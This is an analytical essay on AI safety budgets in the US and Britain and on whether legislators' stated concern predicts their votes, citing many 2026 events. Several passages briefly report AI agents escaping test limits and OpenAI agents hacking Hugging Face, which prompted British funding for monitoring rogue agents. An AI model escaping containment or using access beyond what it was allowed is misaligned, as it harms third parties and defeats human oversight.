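If officials took last year's amounts for granted, the share of new money is the most useful of the four measures, because they decided only on that money. Safety received 2 percent of the old money and 9.1 percent of the new, so this government moved toward safety while still putting most of its additional money into compute. If it divided every future increase in the same way, safety's share of the budget would approach 9.1 percent but never exceed it. If ministers instead reviewed the whole budget from scratch, the 4.1 percent share is the better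 measure of what they chose.

Budget cuts are usually better evidence of priorities than increases, because when a budget grows, every program can get more and no official has to say which one matters least.

### Testing may simply cost less

A small share of the budget need not mean a low priority, because data centers cost far more than tests. If companies release ten powerful models a year and a thorough test of each costs $3 million, a government can test them all for $30 million, and another $30 million would buy very little extra safety. Spending $700 million on computing capacity might still leave most researchers waiting for access. A minister who considered preventing a catastrophe more important than everything else in the budget could therefore sensibly spend only 4 percent of the money on tests.

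Underfunding is also harder to excuse because testing costs so little. In the first year of the example, $10 million would have paid for three tests and left seven models untested. Testing those seven would have taken another $20 million, or 4 percent of the compute budget. A minister who refused to move that money would have revealed more about their priorities than the 2 percent share does.

The best measure of a budget is therefore the share of the necessary work it covers, which requires an estimate of what that work costs. IFP, a US think tank, argues that the government could gain the capacity to anticipate national security developments in AI for about $100 million, the price of one F-35A fighter. IFP is campaigning for more money for the US testing center, so its estimate may be high, but the center's budget is far below it.

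### The United States: a small center in a shrinking agency

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main body for testing advanced AI models. Congress gave it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The center was called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the new name. Despite the changes of president, name and official language, Congress set aside $10 million for it again in fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members ask for more.

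NIST's own figure for 2026 is $11 million. The next table compares this with funding for NIST's other work on emerging technologies, using NIST figures from Gates and Szakal and from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The fiscal 2027 request is the president's.

| Program, in millions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11 | 28 | +155% |
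| Other AI work at NIST | 45 | 45 | 0% |
| Quantum technology at NIST | 90 | 62 | −31% |
| Biotechnology at NIST | 57 | 38 | −33% |
| All of NIST, without members' own projects | 1,184 | 854 | −28% |

The House Science Committee puts the CAISI request at $27 million, while NIST puts it at $28 million. The committee counts only the $16.1 million planned for new work, but NIST's figure also appears to include $0.9 million of routine adjustments. NIST's other AI work covers research and measurement that could serve safety, competitiveness or both. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ.

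The request comes closer to Samuelson's conditions than most budgets do. One administration wrote it, the total was falling, and CAISI's increase came with cuts to quantum technology and biotechnology in the same part of the agency. An official who considered testing AI models unimportant would have had an easy excuse to cut that too. The request would also pay for 34 new staff positions in AI. According to FedScoop, Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". On this reading, the administration continued the work after it dropped the word "safety".

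CAISI works on competitiveness as well as safety. According to NIST (2026), its focus areas are spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Gates and Szakal first justify the extra money by citing the aim of "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They then list testing AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and analyzing Chinese models. Testing whether a Chinese model can help someone make a biological weapon serves both safety and competitiveness. The request therefore shows that the administration ranks evaluating AI above quantum research at NIST, but not that it ranks safety above competitiveness.

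Safety compares much less favorably with spending on AI development. Government Executive reports that the 2027 request included $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, partly to support seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. That is about $43 for every dollar requested for CAISI. In July 2026, Kratsios also announced $5 billion for AI in scientific research. Kovac reports that this money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies while total federal research funding fell. The $5 billion may overlap with the Energy Department's $1.2 billion, so adding them could double-count some of the money. The $5 billion is still strong evidence of priority, because other research would have to shrink to pay for it.

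In March 2024, under President Biden, NIST (2024) requested an increase of $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards, nearly three times the increase that the Trump administration later sought. Congress funded fiscal 2025 with a stopgap law that mostly repeated the previous year's amounts. Biden's officials spoke far more about safety than Trump's, and the larger request is consistent with that, but a president gives up little by requesting money when Congress makes the final decision. The same applies to Trump's request for CAISI.

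Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the current stopgap law expires on December 11, 2026. Such laws usually hold spending near the previous year's rate, so CAISI probably still has about $11 million a year. The House version would give NIST $171 million more than the president requested, excluding members' own projects. The difference comes from keeping a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers, and NIST's laboratories would get slightly less than he requested. CAISI, a testing center with a few dozen staff, lacks the local defenders in Congress that manufacturing centers across the country have.

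A House committee has also advanced a bill to authorize CAISI's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization permits spending, but the agency receives no money until a separate appropriations law provides it. Members can therefore support a generous authorization without taking money from another program.

The totals also depend on which programs count as safety. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. Export controls both keep powerful AI from hostile governments and preserve the American lead. Counting the whole bureau as safety spending would raise the 2027 total from $28 million to about $442 million, while counting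 it as competitiveness spending would make CAISI look even smaller. Neither count is right, because most of the bureau's work does not concern AI.

### Britain: a steady baseline, then a sudden increase

Britain's AI Security Institute received £66 million in 2025/26, out of a research budget that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put at £13.9 billion. The institute's planned budget from 2026/27 was £60 million a year, 9 percent less in cash terms, while the department's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation.

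During this period the government promised to make Britain a leader in both AI safety and AI development. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave £2 billion to a plan for expanding AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI's £240 million came out of that £2 billion, so 12 percent of the plan's money went to safety testing.

| Program | Public money | Purpose |
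|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025 plan | £240m over four years | Testing and research on AI risks |
| AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120m extra | The same |
| Sovereign AI Unit, 2025 plan | Up to £500m | Building up British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI Fund, October 2026 | £60m extra | Investing in British AI companies |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750m | Computing for university researchers |
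| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | £1.6bn over four years | Research and other work on AI |

The supercomputer figure comes from Pinsent Masons, a law firm, and the UKRI figure from the UK government, which notes that UKRI's total includes some work UKRI does for DSIT. The rows may therefore overlap, so adding them all up could count some money twice. It is safer to compare AISI with only the Sovereign AI programs and the supercomputer. Under the 2025 plans, AISI received £240 million and the other two up to £1,250 million, so AISI's share of the combined total was at least 16 percent. With the money from October 2026, the figures are £360 million and £1,310 million, and the share is 22 percent.

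Some of the spending counted as compute in this comparison also supports safety work. AISI has used Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for research including a study of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. Counting that computing time as safety spending would increase safety's share, but no published figure shows by how much.

The October 2026 increase came after AI agents escaped their test limits that summer. In September, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether companies' voluntary safety commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days before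 the budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for protection against biological threats, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for cyber defenses. Narayan said a new biosecurity laboratory would help ensure Britain "leads the world in AI safety and security".

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the total for these four programs at £415 million, or 67 percent of the £621 million that the announcement itemizes. The share is much smaller under a stricter definition of AI safety. Of the biosecurity money, £65 million is for monitoring disease and developing medical countermeasures, which would be useful even if AI did not exist. The cyber defense money includes £25 million to support British AI and security companies.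 AISI's £120 million, the part most clearly aimed at risks from AI models themselves, is 19 percent of the total. On budget day, Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* a further £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI agents that operate outside their controls, within a package of more than £700 million.

The strongest evidence that British ministers had moved toward safety is how they split the new money. AISI's budget rose by £120 million and the Sovereign AI Fund's by £60 million, so safety testing received two-thirds of the new money for these two programs, compared with about a third of the old money. AISI had faced a planned cut, but the new money raises its four-year total by 50 percent if it covers the same years. According to Koopman, the chancellor, John Healey, argued in the Commons that no area needs the state more clearly than AI, and in this case spending rose too.

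There is also a good argument that growth remained the main aim. The Treasury's announcement presents security as a condition for economic opportunity, since investors and public services will not adopt AI that they consider dangerous, so a minister who cared only about growth could have approved the same security programs. The most valuable help for AI companies may also be absent from the budget, as with the South Wales Growth Zone, where the expected investment is about 2,000 times the public contribution. Spending figures also don't settle the committee's question about voluntary commitments, because a legal duty to report incidents or submit models for testing would cost the Treasury very little and would cost developers more.

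OpenAI and Anthropic also support the safety effort, having offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. Credits cost a company less than their listed value and get the laboratory's scientists using its products. They also let the government announce a larger safety program without giving up anything else.

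Comparing the same kind of institution in two countries avoids some of these problems, because testing a model costs about as much in London as in Washington. AISI's planned £60 million a year is worth about $80 million, roughly seven times CAISI's $11 million, although the American economy is nearly eight times the size of Britain's. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI can draw on experts in other federal agencies and AISI pays for a wide program of research. Still, a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to accounting alone, and readers could not infer it from the New Delhi summit declaration, which both governments endorsed.

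## Do stated views predict votes and laws?

Policymakers' votes, the bills they sign and the orders they give their staff are the best evidence of what they want on AI rules that cost a government little. Comparing these acts with their earlier statements measures the statements' predictive validity, or how well they predict later behavior.

The argument that calling AI safety important forecasts very little has four premises:

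- Nearly all policymakers say that AI safety matters, so the answer can't separate a bill's future supporters from its opponents.
- Where policymakers do differ in how much they say it matters, the difference adds little to what their party and their positions on specific policies already reveal.
- A legislator can be sincerely concerned and still oppose any particular bill.
- Whether a bill becomes law depends more on the few people who control the agenda, and on organized interests, than on how many legislators are concerned.

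### Specific positions and general importance

In 2001 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart tested whether candidates' answers to a questionnaire matched their later votes in Congress. The voter information group Project Vote Smart had asked candidates in 1996 and 1998 for their positions on specific policies on issues such as abortion, gun control and taxes. Ansolabehere and his colleagues used the answers to place each candidate on a liberal-conservative scale, then estimated how much each roll-call vote depended on that score and how much on party. The answers predicted votes well even after the researchers accounted for party. Party also had a separate effect on roughly 40 percent of the votes, most often the close ones.

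Project Vote Smart published members' answers, so opponents could use them in advertisements against a member who later voted the other way. The answers were therefore not cheap talk. Answers to a confidential survey of officials carry no such risk, so they may predict votes less well even if the questions are equally specific.

Tracy Sulkin's research on campaigns is evidence against the skeptical argument, because campaigning on an issue is more like saying it is important than taking a position on it. In a 2011 book, Sulkin compared the issues that members of Congress had emphasized in their campaigns with the bills they later introduced and cosponsored, and found that members were more active on the issues they had campaigned on. But airtime used for one issue can't be used for another, so a campaign theme is more like a ranking than a rating. Sulkin also measured members' activity, not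 whether their bills passed, and only a few percent of the bills introduced in Congress become law.

Evidence about voters supports the skeptical argument. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison used American election surveys and an experiment with invented candidates to examine whether people give more weight to issues they call personally important when choosing a candidate. Voters' positions helped explain their choices, but their ratings of importance added little. This finding applies only loosely to legislators, who vote on one bill at a time and don't weigh many issues in a single choice.

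Survey questions can predict behavior better when they ask about the specific behavior. In 1979 Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard reported how well women's attitudes predicted their use of the contraceptive pill over the following two years. The correlation with use was 0.08 for attitude to birth control in general, 0.32 for attitude to the pill, and 0.57 for attitude to using the pill in the next two years. Asking policymakers whether AI safety is important resembles the first question, and asking whether they would vote for a particular bill this session resembles the last.

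A survey answer is useful for forecasting only if it improves on what the forecaster already knows, which in a legislature includes each member's party. Suppose a legislature has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and 45 Democrats and 15 Republicans vote for an AI testing bill. In an earlier survey, 95 of the 100 had called AI safety important, and the other five were all Republicans who later voted no. The table shows how many votes a forecaster would predict correctly with different information.

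| Information used | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party only | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Party and whether AI safety is important | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Whether the member would vote for this bill | 48 | 43 | 91 |

In this example, the importance question doesn't improve the forecast, because the forecaster already expected those five Republicans to vote no. Answers to the question about the bill are more useful because they identify 12 of the 15 Republicans who broke with their party. Nobody has published a test like this for AI legislation. It would require a pollster to match confidential answers to named members' votes, and few members would agree to that.

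### State legislators and the laws they passed

The closest substitute is *How New Issues Become Polarized*, in which Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff pair a survey of US state legislators with case studies of AI laws. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

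Ninety-six percent supported careful management of AI, but agreement fell as the questions became more specific. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, and 64 percent would support privacy legislation. Only 45 percent would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, although this was the second most popular kind of legislation in the survey.

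The parties also moved apart when the questions turned from concern to means, or to subjects on which they already disagreed.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
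| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is around 18 points. The six-point gap on social and ethical risks could easily be due to chance, but the 29-point gap on formal regulation could not. Republicans are overrepresented, but weighting the parties to their true shares would only raise support for formal regulation from about 47 to 51 percent. The 98 percent who did not respond are a bigger worry, because they were probably less interested in AI.

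Jacobson and colleagues then examined how AI regulation passed in three states between 2019 and 2022.

| Measure | What it did | How legislators voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened documents on pretrial risk assessment tools to the public | Unanimously in favor |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to notify job candidates and get consent before AI reviewed their video interviews | Bipartisan support |
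| Illinois, 2021 | Required some employers using AI in hiring to report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing and report the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Concern about AI explains little of this pattern. The Idaho bill first required proof that the tools, which help courts decide whom to release before trial, were free of bias. Opponents denied there was any racial bias to correct, and the sponsor, a Republican, dropped the requirement and kept the part on transparency. One of the bill's strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when courts release more people without bail. Its executive director helped draft the bill and testified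 for it. The vote was unanimous partly because the bill required little and an established industry wanted it.

In Colorado, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed the insurance bill or sought major changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses testified against it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Some of the Republicans who had spoken against regulating insurers voted for this bill. Their general view of AI had probably not changed much in a year, but different people were asking for their votes.

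Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". A survey would count both Republicans and Democrats as supporters of notification rules, but Republicans may have accepted them because the rules implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while Democrats may have accepted them as a step toward stricter rules.

The study can't directly test whether stated views predict votes and laws, because the researchers did not match answers to votes and most of the laws passed before the survey began. They also studied only regulations that passed. State legislators introduced about 150 AI bills in those years, and the researchers found 19 possible cases of enacted legislation, five of which were regulations. Bills that died in committee might show more clearly what legislators who favored careful management were unwilling to do.

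### What senators say and what they sign

Researchers can compare what individual members of Congress say with what they do. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (November 2026) announced a public tracker that grades members of the next Congress on their statements about catastrophic risk from AI. Forty-two senators and 120 House members get an A or B, which means they treat the risk seriously in their statements. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", gets an A, and Chuck Schumer gets a B. The tracker separately records members' positions on four safety topics, which are likely to predict their votes better than the grades do.

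These numbers show that policymakers' stated views on AI differ. Almost all policymakers will endorse careful management, but well under half have publicly treated catastrophe as a serious possibility. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Because policymakers differ this much on catastrophe, their statements about it could, at least in principle, help to forecast votes.

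The grades contain errors. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly. If Claude gave a lower grade to one in ten House members who deserved an A or B, and an A or B to one in ten who didn't, about 96 members would deserve an A or B. The reported total of 120 would include 86 of them and 34 members who deserved lower grades.

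Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026, relied even more heavily on AI. Claude searched for members' public statements, and an OpenAI model scored them. Roe found few members who had said anything that took artificial general intelligence seriously, and no clear partisan divide among those who had. The higher count in November may reflect a real change after the summer's incidents and the public warnings from AI company employees in September, but the two projects used different scales. Both also count silence as a lack of concern, so a senator who worries privately gets a low grade.

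The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) is one test of what those concerned members will sign. According to the U.S. Senate's *S. 2938* (2025), Republican Josh Hawley introduced it with Democrat Richard Blumenthal on September 29, 2025. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing program before release. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes the main provisions. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including open-source ones. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part. The department would also have to draw up options for extreme cases, including nationalization.

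In March 2026 the Republican Marsha Blackburn cosponsored the bill. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), this might help it get a hearing, because Blackburn sits on the Commerce Committee, which was responsible for it. But by June the committee had taken no action and the bill still had only two cosponsors. Even if the tracker gives Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn all an A or B, they make up 3 of 42 concerned senators, or 7 percent. The true number may be lower, since Blackburn entered the race for governor of Tennessee and may not sit in the next Senate.

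The gap between stated concern and cosponsorship is weaker evidence of cheap talk than it looks. The tracker includes statements from September 2026 or later, while the cosponsor count dates from June, so some senators may have become concerned, or signed, after June. Newly elected senators had no chance to sign. Cosponsorship is also too rare for a good test. If 42 of 100 senators are concerned and three back a bill, the correlation between concern and backing can't exceed 0.21, by the same formula that limits correlations for near-unanimous answers. Amram's grades will be more useful for forecasting votes in 2027, because the statements will predate those votes.

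### Why a concerned senator might not sign

Some concerned senators may think S. 2938 goes too far. Giving a government department the model weights creates another place a foreign government could steal them from, and a senator who values open-source AI might object to the bill covering it. Others may think the bill is too weak, because testing doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

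They also had many alternatives. In mid-September, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee with subpoena power, and John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. The top Democrat on the Commerce Committee had her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Republican John Kennedy proposed a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. By the end of September, even Hawley was promoting another bill, which would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

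If the 42 senators had divided evenly among six such proposals, each would have had only seven backers. The number of cosponsors on one bill therefore understates how many senators would vote for some kind of AI safety law, though it may still be a fair guide to that bill's chances.

Supporters of regulation also disagree about what else a law should do. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* describes one possible coalition of progressives and populist conservatives who want to restrain AI companies, and another of moderates from both parties who would combine safeguards with faster adoption. The center favors the second group and describes the first unflatteringly. A member of either group could truthfully call AI safety important and still vote against the other's bill.

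A senator may also see little point in signing a bill that is unlikely to pass. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, so the 42 senators would fall 18 short. The 120 House members would be 98 short of a majority. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

### Who controls the agenda

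Events in September 2026 show how a few people can hold up a law that many say is urgent. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill by Klobuchar, Thune and Ted Cruz was the only one with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week. Klobuchar said Congress clearly needed "to act now and not wait". Thune led the Senate majority and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, so the bill had the backing of the people best placed to move it.

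By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement on the text and that the committee could not take it up before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). All three senators wanted a law against catastrophic risks, so they would have given the same answer to a survey question about importance.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he would recall members for a vote "if we had the solution", but signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. Nobody could hold him to that offer, because he would decide what counted as a solution. His warning that Congress should not "smother American innovation" was a better guide to what the House would do, because it showed which concern he put first.

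Senators can also pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects, a procedure called unanimous consent. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, report that Kennedy planned to try this with the kill-switch bill because other AI legislation would be "impossible" before the election. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that a Republican objection stopped Mark Warner, a Democrat, from passing his AI safety bill this way, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. The objection is some evidence of the objecting senator's views, but the other senators' silence is almost no evidence of theirs, since a senator who opposes a bill has no need to object once a colleague has.

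### A vote of 99 to 1

Votes can have ceiling effects too. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from President Trump's tax and spending bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. Supporters of AI safety laws can cite this as the Senate's strongest vote in their favor.

The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws is weak evidence of concern about AI safety. Senators had several other reasons to oppose the moratorium. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general saw it as an attack on states' rights. Blackburn, who sponsored the amendment to remove it, wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and musicians' rights. Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Because the vote was nearly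 unanimous, its correlation with a later, evenly split vote could be no more than 0.10.

The House vote on the same provision is misleading in the opposite direction. In May 2025 the House passed the whole bill, which included a ten-year moratorium, by 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no. Treating the House vote as a vote on AI would therefore misclassify her as a supporter of the moratorium.

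The Senate's near-unanimous 2025 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws was a poor predictor of what senators would negotiate a year later. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft under negotiation would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar, who were negotiating the main bipartisan bill, had all voted to remove the moratorium. They may not have changed their minds, since the choice in 2025 was between state laws and almost no rules, while the 2026 draft would replace state laws with federal ones. A senator's vote can depend on the alternative on offer, just as majorities in the polls on halting AI development did.

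### The Pentagon puts speed first

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, was unusually plain about putting speed first. It issued three memos on AI and innovation on January 9, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its developers and users intend, but in a memo about management it could also mean agreement between offices. Hegseth puts speed first under either meaning.

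Unlike the summit declarations, the memo ranks the two aims and backs the ranking with orders. The Department of War (2026) requires monthly progress reports on its flagship AI projects and a first demonstration to users within six months. It also gave each military department, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to name at least three more projects that would follow the same pace, and superiors will know if officials miss these deadlines.

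The contrast with the national security survey, which ran a few months later, supports the idea that policy doesn't follow from the number of people concerned. Many of its respondents had served in the Defense Department, and a forecaster who averaged their answers on speed and safety would have expected a balanced strategy. But the department's political leadership set the strategy, so one official's ranking was more useful for predicting it than all 111 answers. Many respondents were also former officials, who had no say in the strategy.

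### Where near-unanimity matched the law

Some near-unanimous answers do match what legislators enact. For example, 96 percent of national security practitioners wanted only humans to decide on using nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress had already included a statement in the annual defense act that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

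Writing that principle into law was nearly as easy as agreeing with it in a survey. Military leaders already accepted it, no company was selling a system that would launch missiles by itself, and the statement required no new spending. The clause was also a tiny part of a law that authorized hundreds of billions of dollars for defense, so members gave up nothing for it by voting for the act. Because the law came before the survey, respondents may have been endorsing a policy they already knew, which makes the match weaker evidence that stated views predict laws.

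Human control of other weapons carries more military risk, because an army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't, and support for it in the survey was much lower. The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed the question in its version of the next defense act, which it approved on June 10, 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's framework stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, largely following language from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. But the committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.
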